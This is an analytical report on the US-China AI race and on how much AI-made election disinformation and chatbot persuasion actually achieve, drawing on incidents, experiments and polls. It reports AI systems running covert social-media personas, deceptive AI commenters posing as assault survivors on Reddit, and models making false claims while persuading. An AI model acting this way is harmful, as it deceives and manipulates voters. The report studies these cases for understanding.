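Safety promises have proved weak under competition, though it is often hard to show that competition was the reason. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report in *Fortune* that OpenAI never kept the promise. A laboratory short of chips would have been tempted to use them for new models, but internal disputes or a change of research plans could also explain what happened.

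In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and in the accompanying post Hassabis and a colleague explained the decision by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI. Two months later OpenAI added to its safety policy that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

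A conditional promise of this kind makes sense in a stag hunt, where a player does best to hold back only while others do. But if every company's promise is conditional, the least careful company can release all the others from theirs.

Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 is harder to explain as a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which no company would slow down alone. As described earlier, it delayed work on its next model while Google kept releasing new ones. Anthropic may have feared a catastrophe enough to accept the disadvantage. It may also have expected a reputation for care to attract customers and investors or to influence Congress, in which case the delay hurt it less than it seemed to.

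Governments can also change companies' incentives by law, while no authority can do the same to governments. If the law imposed the same delay on every American developer, as Amodei proposes, none would lose ground to another by complying. Washington could therefore remove much of the pressure that companies describe without any agreement with Beijing.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In the models, a country's choice often depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. Governments have misjudged this before, including in the race that people most often compare with the pursuit of AGI.

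German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed to be taking an interest. Many physicists, some of them refugees from Hitler, joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany was ahead.

In 1942, German officials concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small just as the American project was becoming a vast industrial effort. German scientists misjudged how far the Americans had got. British intelligence secretly recorded ten of them in captivity in August 1945, and some at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

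The American decision to build the bomb was still reasonable given what Washington knew, even though it was wrong about Germany. If Hitler alone had obtained the bomb, the result would have been so terrible that even a fairly small chance of it justified the effort.

In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In a stag hunt, such news would stop the race. Yet the Manhattan Project continued at full speed, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist who left it on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. By then the United States had other uses for the bomb, against Japan and as a source of influence over the Soviet Union. Being the only country with the bomb had become attractive in itself, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state gains by racing even if its rival does not.

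Belief in a missile gap began with real evidence. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles to make his country look stronger than it was, and some American estimates put the number at hundreds within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, photographs from the first American spy satellites had helped intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Kennedy's government still went on to plan a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

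Satellites corrected that estimate, but they cannot show how good the models in a data centre are, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI might last longer. Companies in both countries also gain from exaggerating Chinese progress.

Correcting the mistake about missiles did not calm both sides either. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev looked for a quick way to narrow the gap, and many historians think this was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a follower that learns it is far behind gives up trying to overtake.

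## How much AI-made disinformation and interference achieve

The number of fake posts or accounts, the figure most often reported, is a poor guide to the harm influence operations do, because both the people who run them and the companies that sell tools to detect them have reasons to exaggerate. Like Khrushchev, who exaggerated his missiles to look stronger, the operators want to impress, in their case funders who expect results. The companies want customers.

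Disinformation does harm in four steps. Somebody produces it, people see it, some of them change their beliefs, and those beliefs change how they vote or how their institutions work. AI has made the first step far cheaper, but that matters only if the other three follow.

### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters began receiving phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged them not to take part. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the calls as an instance of AI-enabled political manipulation. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant, had paid a magician from New Orleans $150 to make the recording. The magician told NBC News that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1.

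New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Nobody knows how many people listened to the end, and nobody seems to have measured how many believed the message or stayed at home because of it. Biden was not on the ballot, but he won on write-in votes by more than 50,000, so he would still have won if the calls had kept 25,000 of his supporters at home. The same calls could have mattered in a race decided by a few hundred votes.

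The calls had a clearer effect on institutions. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that the existing law on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million, although in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI. News programmes across the country played the recording, so far more people probably heard it as a warning than received the original calls.

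### What AI changes about production

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned critic of the company, says an information operation of a quality that was impossible in 2016 is now "super, super cheap". She adds, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026), that operators can get past content moderation by changing each post slightly until some get through.

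American campaigns have quickly adopted AI-generated advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted about $50,000 in spending on them in the 2024 election cycle. By the last weekend before the midterms of 3 November 2026, it had identified close to 300 such advertisements and over $187 million in spending, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

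That $187 million was spent on promoting the advertisements, at more than $600,000 each. A campaign can now make a convincing video for very little money, but it still has to pay to get the video seen.

Deceptive content was also cheap to make before AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made the deceptive content in the rest cheaply without AI, for example by misleadingly editing a real video or putting a false caption on an old photograph. AI helps most when an operation needs a lot of fluent text in a foreign language, or an imitation of a voice that listeners will recognise.

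Developers' safeguards do not stop chatbots from producing disinformation either. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, tested popular chatbots during 2026. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, its researcher Ahmed (2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even their own.

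### How many people see it

Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, studied about 274,000 posts on six midterm races between 31 August and 19 October 2026. It classed around 19,300 of the 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated, and linked roughly one post in nine to them. In Georgia, such accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the candidates for governor. Yet real users received 99.8% of the views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report.

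Fake accounts made up more than a tenth of the accounts counted but drew only 0.2% of views. The comparison is rough, because the count of accounts covers four platforms and the share of views only one. Cyabra also did not establish who ran the networks. Still, the figures show that volume can greatly overstate reach. One profile in Kansas, created in April, had posted nearly 11,000 messages.

Chinese operations have had similar trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles before the midterms. A Chinese operation without AI did much better in Canada in 2025. Canadian officials said that a popular news account on the Chinese app WeChat, which they linked to the Communist Party, had published posts about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, that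 drew between one and three million views. Unlike an operation that starts with new accounts, this one already had readers.

In October 2026, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes told Politico that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the campaign used deepfake celebrities to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. Warner and Himes are Democrats, but both sit on intelligence committees, and US intelligence agencies also attributed the campaign to Russia.

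Other videos misused the names and photographs of ordinary people. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes a fake newscast that attributed invented claims about Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, to one of his former interns. Another video showed a supposed former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, judged that both probably came from Storm-1516, a Russian network that targeted Kamala Harris in 2024. X removed the original posts, but copies stayed online. Some had hundreds of shares, which is very few compared with the more than 18 million registered voters in Texas.

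In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes Linvill as saying that the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A local newspaper gives a false story readers and some credibility, but nobody has reported how many people read these stories.

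AI search tools may also help disinformation overcome its limited reach. On 20 October, a video falsely accused Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools later repeated some of its claims. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that this gave the claims more credibility than any social media post could. A survey cited by The Standard found that one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, so a false answer may influence them more than a post they would scroll past. But only 1% of those surveyed considered AI their most credible source on the election.

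All these figures cover only operations that somebody caught. Graphika and Cyabra can find networks that post in unison far more easily than ones that don't. An account that passes as an ordinary neighbour and persuades people quietly would not appear in the figures. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that federal cooperation with the states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

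### Coordinated AI personas

Older bot networks could be detected because they repeated the same text. A language model can give each account its own biography, opinions and style, and have it reply to other users. Hundreds of such personas could join a forum months before an election, support the same fringe opinion with different arguments, and make it look common.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its Claude models to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The operator used the models to write comments and to determine when each persona should like, share or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The operator seems to have preferred steady contact to attention, so the lack of viral content is weaker evidence of failure than it would be for a video meant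 to spread.

An experiment on the discussion site Reddit suggests how persuasive such personas might be. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the personas claimed experiences such as surviving sexual assault. In a draft, the researchers reported that the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. They dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected to the deception, so the result never went through peer review. It also may not apply to most voters, who, unlike people in that forum, never ask for opposing arguments.

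### Experiments on changing minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, measured how much chatbots change the views of people who engage with them. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked by text with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. Compared with a control group, models told simply to be persuasive raised agreement by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence raised it by 10.6.

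Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many warnings about AI have focused on messages tailored to each voter. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more, but instructions that produced more claims also produced more false ones. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

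The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it became no more convincing. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that a hostile state could use a chatbot to persuade people mostly with true facts chosen to favour one side, which fact-checkers and rules against disinformation would do little to stop.

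In the same study, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also used a second model to choose the most persuasive of 12 possible replies from a small open-weight model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as that of a far larger commercial model. A country that trails in AI can therefore still have a persuasive chatbot, though this may not hold for systems far more capable than those of early 2025.

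Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Rand told *Scientific American* that this was "not a huge effect", though Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

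The shifts were larger elsewhere, reaching double figures on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Ratings moved by ten points on average in Canada and Poland, according to a report by *Nature*'s news staff relayed by the website Brewminate. This may be because most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, while few Massachusetts voters had thought much about psychedelics. If so, chatbots threaten referendums and obscure local contests more than presidential elections.

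Someone who goes from 20 to 23 on such a scale still votes for the other candidate, so a rise of three points is not a gain of 3% of the vote.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI would change politics less if campaigns could already hire people who persuade just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can match AI, using four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, a human or an AI tried to change someone's mind about one of ten British policies in a text conversation. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

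| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters did not become significantly more persuasive after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place. No individual human reliably beat the AI.

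Speed explains most of the difference. The AI sent nearly 300 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

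In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can also increase political action, using real British petitions and models that hid their purpose. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that changing people's opinions does not reliably predict changing their behaviour, and that the fact-heavy conversations that work best on opinions work less well on political action.

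### How long the effects last

In the large British study of 2025, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after the conversation, compared with about a third in the American one. The researchers behind the 2026 experiments contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

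It is remarkable that a single 14-minute chat still had any effect ten months later. But the effect decays enough that a conversation in January does little to change a vote in November. An operator would have to reach people in the last weeks before the election, when other campaigns are also competing for their attention, or talk to them repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

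### Why a campaign is not a paid study

People in these studies had agreed to take part, were paid, and had nothing else on their screens. In the *Nature* experiment they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. A campaign, by contrast, has to get a chatbot in front of voters who are tired, busy or uninterested in politics.

In surveys with more than 10,000 participants, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found chatbots about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. On immigration, both chatbots and videos increased support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and the increase was about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that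 offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

From these results, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuaded, against $100 for video advertisements. The comparison assumes that a chatbot keeps all of its experimental effect in the real world, while a video keeps only 1%, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected a video to keep 14%. At that rate, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot.

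Newer chatbots may now be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that they outperformed the advertisements in the same kind of survey. That result applies to people already in a conversation with a chatbot, and it doesn't show whether they would choose to start one.

Suppose a foreign operator wants to influence an election in a state with five million voters and gets 1% of them to talk to a chatbot a month before the vote. If the conversations persuade 3% of those 50,000 people to switch candidates, and a third of the switches last, the operator changes 500 votes. Each switch changes the margin between the two candidates by two votes, so the margin changes by 1,000. That is far too little to change the result of most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by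 537 votes in 2000.

### What happened in elections

Deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud mostly did not flood the 2024 elections, although The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that many experts had expected them to in what would be the "first AI election". Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a reassuring figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion from different evidence.

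Romania is the most serious exception, because an online influence operation there contributed to the annulment of a presidential election. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, won the first round after campaigning largely on TikTok. Romania's intelligence services described a coordinated operation that involved about 25,000 accounts and resembled Russian methods, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for part of the promotion that helped him. Nobody has shown how many votes the operation won, or that AI was important to it.

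In a case similar to the robocall, a fake news broadcast days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election showed Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, announcing her withdrawal. She won with about 63% of the vote. In Moldova that autumn, the pro-European governing party kept its majority despite a large Russian campaign that, according to the Moldovan authorities, included buying votes and spreading disinformation.

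The American midterms of 2026 were the largest test so far. Republican candidates received more than 90% of the support from AI-generated advertising, and many of them lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). El-Sayed and Talarico, both targets of false AI-generated videos, won. CNA reports that foreign efforts appeared minimal overall, without the surge officials had expected around election day. It also reports no sign of hacked voting systems or altered counts.

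Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that AI advertisements often failed because they were absurd. One showed El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians in bronze armour inside a Trojan horse. A Texas voter remembered thinking that the ones he saw were clearly fake, but could not recall their message. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that viewers will be unable to tell real from fake by 2028.

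These results are much better evidence against a decisive effect than against a small one. The Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted, so an advertisement that lowered El-Sayed's vote share by one percentage point would have gone unnoticed. Measuring such an effect would require showing the advertisements in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. Campaigns seldom do this, and foreign intelligence services never disclose doing it.

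Researchers have come closest to tracing disinformation all the way from posts to votes with the Russian campaign of 2016. Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the Russian accounts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds. They found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in opinion or voting. About 70% of the exposure was concentrated in 1% of the users, most of whom were already strong Republicans. However, Russia did not have today's AI in 2016, and the study left out the stolen Democratic emails that Russia leaked, which reached far more people through news coverage.

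### When people doubt true evidence

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the recording, and the claim becomes more plausible as the public learns what AI can do. In August 2024 Trump falsely said that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people attended the rally and many cameras filmed it.

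In five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues told participants about a politician's real scandal, then showed some of them his claim that the story was misinformation. The denial won back some support among participants who had only read about the scandal, but did little among those who had seen a video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were still rare. If people now trust video less, such denials may work better against video evidence too.

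Once the public knows that fakes exist, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake without having to make a fake, spread it or have any technical skill. This benefit, called the liar's dividend, is easy to miss in studies that count fake posts. Technical checks offer limited help. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a damaging video is real may get a useless answer, since most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify content they had generated themselves.

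### Whether attention limits the harm

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They said the internet already held far more false content than anyone could read, so adding more would change little. Most people see little misinformation, and the minority who see a lot usually seek it out because it fits what they already believe. More convincing fakes would also have little effect, since crude ones already satisfy that demand.

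The figures from 2026 fit this argument well. Fake accounts posted heavily but got almost no views, and campaigns spent millions to get people to watch videos that cost little to make. If attention is the limit, cheaper production adds to the content that people already ignore.

But the argument applies less to chatbots than to posts. People do not seek out most fake posts, whereas hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could slant its answers without having to find an audience. Chatbots can also repeat other people's falsehoods, as Google's and Microsoft's did with the claims about Talarico. The 2026 persuasion experiments suggest that a slanted chatbot would be persuasive, but they used models instructed to argue for one side, which users might notice in an everyday assistant.

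Another reply is that researchers have been looking for the wrong harm. Experts told CNA that the real damage of 2026 may have been deeper division and lost trust, and Judge Hogue took a similar view of Canada. Someone who sees hundreds of fakes over several years may believe none of them and still conclude that nothing can be trusted. An experiment that compares opinions before and after one conversation would not detect this. Neither would a study of votes, because distrustful people may vote as they did before.

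This reply is plausible but hard to test. Everyone is exposed to the same fakes, so there is no unexposed group to compare with. Trust in the US government also fell steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, long before social media, and wars, scandals and economic crises are obvious alternative causes. Warnings about disinformation may also cause some of the damage. Yan and colleagues found that people who often followed news about AI worried more about AI misinformation, although worried people may follow such news more closely.

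Studies of single elections cannot settle whether the slow harm is real, no matter how many find no effect, but researchers could look for signs of it in other ways. They could follow the same people for several years and record how many fakes they encounter, or check whether politicians lose less support than they used to over true recordings of wrongdoing. If trust fell fastest among the people who saw the most fakes, even after allowing for their politics, the case for a slow harm would be much stronger.

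## How the two threats are ranked

It may take years to learn whether fakes slowly destroy trust, but governments have to divide their money and attention now. Voters, experts and officials have all said what worries them about AI, but hardly anyone has asked them to choose between a rival's lead and disinformation at home. Most published rankings therefore offer only indirect evidence on that choice.

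### What Americans tell pollsters

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Each respondent considered five of the problems, estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated from 0 to 3 how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

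On average, respondents gave fake and harmful online content a 69% chance of affecting many Americans, and an AI arms race with China a 60% chance. They rated the two almost equally important, at 2.53 and 2.52, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. But someone who feared the arms race itself could have given the arms race item the same score as someone who feared that China would win.

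Later pollsters have mostly asked whether AI should be developed quickly or cautiously. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The think tank has long argued for staying ahead of China, so it is unlikely to have slanted the question towards caution.

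In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% wanted both the lead and the rules. Most of them can't have been counting on a growing lead, because only 12% of respondents thought the country was moving ahead of others in AI, while 22% thought it was falling behind.

*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, which asked about leadership in AI without mentioning any cost. 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes towards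 China, not from fears about AI in particular.

In the 2018 survey, people with computer science or engineering degrees rated AI's problems less important than other respondents did. The two surveys measured different things seven years apart, but together they suggest that a government advised mainly by technologists will hear more about leading in AI and less about its dangers than it would from the public.

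Americans still had mixed views in the autumn of 2026. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September, most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet the most common answer on pace was to slow development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

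That result is probably the best recent evidence of public priorities, because respondents rated several aims on the same scale. They rated human control well above the contest with China. But the published results do not include a rating for disinformation, so the poll gives more support to people who fear the race than to people who fear interference at home.

### How the wording moves the answers

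These polls differ partly because RAND counted any score of 6 or more as agreement. If it had counted only scores of 8 or more, the share who thought American leadership important would have been about 56% instead of 72%, much closer to the autumn 2026 figure for competing with China.

Poll answers also depend on the choices offered. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious path in AI, polled 1,040 Americans, TIME reported. In one question, respondents chose between a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution, but the wording made caution sound like a way to defend the country against its enemies.

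On another question in that poll, only 50% supported a stricter form of caution, in which the United States would use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. The table compares that question with Gallup's and with two others. One is from the Axios Harris poll, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), and the other is from a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

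| Source and date of poll | Cautious choice | Support | Fast choice | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI | 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall, April–May 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 9% |
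| The Daily Beast, 2025 | Companies should get AI right, even if progress is slower | 77% | Companies should advance quickly despite possible errors | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the country | about 80% | Develop AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |

Mentioning China does not seem to raise support for developing AI quickly by much. About 20% chose speed in the Fox News poll, which named China, and 23% did in the Harris poll, which did not. Support was lowest in Gallup's survey, perhaps because choosing speed there also meant giving up data security, which people value whatever they think of AI. But the polls used different samples at different times, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than an experiment would.

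Answers changed much more when Gallup asked about weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% supported American development of autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup describes the question as being about other countries in general.

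The second figure may be the better guide to what Americans would accept, since 87% of them also thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. But the question was about weapons, and someone can want their country to match a rival's drones without wanting it to reach AGI first.

In an experiment, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to read a nationalist message about the AI race, a message about the risks of an arms race, a message about humanity's common interests, or nothing. Only the message about risks had an effect, and it slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. People who favoured that spending were about as likely as anyone else to favour cooperating with China to avoid an arms race (the correlation was −0.05), although politicians often present the two as opposites.

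### What experts and governments put first

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, surveys people in business, government and universities about global dangers. Its latest survey had over 1,300 respondents and covered 33 risks, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). For 2026 they picked the single risk that worried them most, and for later years they rated how severe each risk would be. The World Economic Forum gives these ranks:

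| Risk | 2026 | 2028 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and similar pressure) | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |

Disinformation ranks above AI's adverse outcomes in every period, but this does not show that respondents considered the threat at home greater, because the list has no entry for a rival building advanced AI first. A respondent who feared that might have chosen geoeconomic confrontation, armed conflict, AI's adverse outcomes, or the concentration of strategic resources and technologies, which came 11th for 2036. Spreading one danger over four entries lowers its rank compared with a danger that has its own entry. The forum suggests that AI came only 30th for 2028 partly because respondents counted its dangers under other headings, including disinformation.

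The ranks also depend heavily on how far ahead people are asked to look. AI's adverse outcomes climb 25 places between 2028 and 2036, the sharpest rise of any risk. People asked about the next two years will therefore rank AI differently from people asked about the next ten, even if they hold the same beliefs about it.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment covers an even shorter period, concentrating on threats "primarily during the next year". The agencies' top concerns at home are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition with major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI comes next, in a chapter on technology. The agencies write that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", that China aims to displace it as the leader by 2030, and that humans must keep control of the machines. They do not mention AGI in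 that discussion, and an assessment focused on the coming year is poorly suited to ranking a danger that may arrive in 2030.

The director of national intelligence's threat assessment omits foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026). When Senator Warner asked the director, Gabbard, whether this meant there was no such threat, she replied that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats", The Record reported. She thus presented the omission as a deliberate ranking. Seven months later, American agencies attributed the campaign of deepfake celebrities to Russia, so the threat had not gone away, even if that campaign achieved little.

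Coverage of AI-made disinformation had already begun to shrink in 2025. That year's assessment mentioned Russian deepfakes but, as Defense One points out, did not describe their purpose or consequences. The tools for making fakes improved throughout this period, so coverage probably shrank more because the government changed what it wanted its agencies to watch than because the danger changed.

An intelligence assessment also leaves out most of the threat at home, because the agencies that write it study foreign dangers. It would not cover an American consultant who cloned a candidate's voice, however much damage he did. Judge Hogue's inquiry had the opposite bias, because Canada's government had asked her to study interference in elections.

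European officials give the threat at home more prominence. The day before the American assessment came out, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI "has taken cognitive warfare to the next level", including in democratic politics. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "European Democracy Shield", a set of measures against foreign manipulation and disinformation. Neither her remark nor the proposal is a ranking of the two threats. European officials may also emphasize the threat at home because Russia is close by and no European company is near enough to the front of the AI race for governments there to think mainly about winning.

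### The Chinese security minister's warning

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an article about AI in the official magazine *China Cyberspace*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* described it as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control". This description makes Chen sound like Americans who fear AI that nobody can stop.

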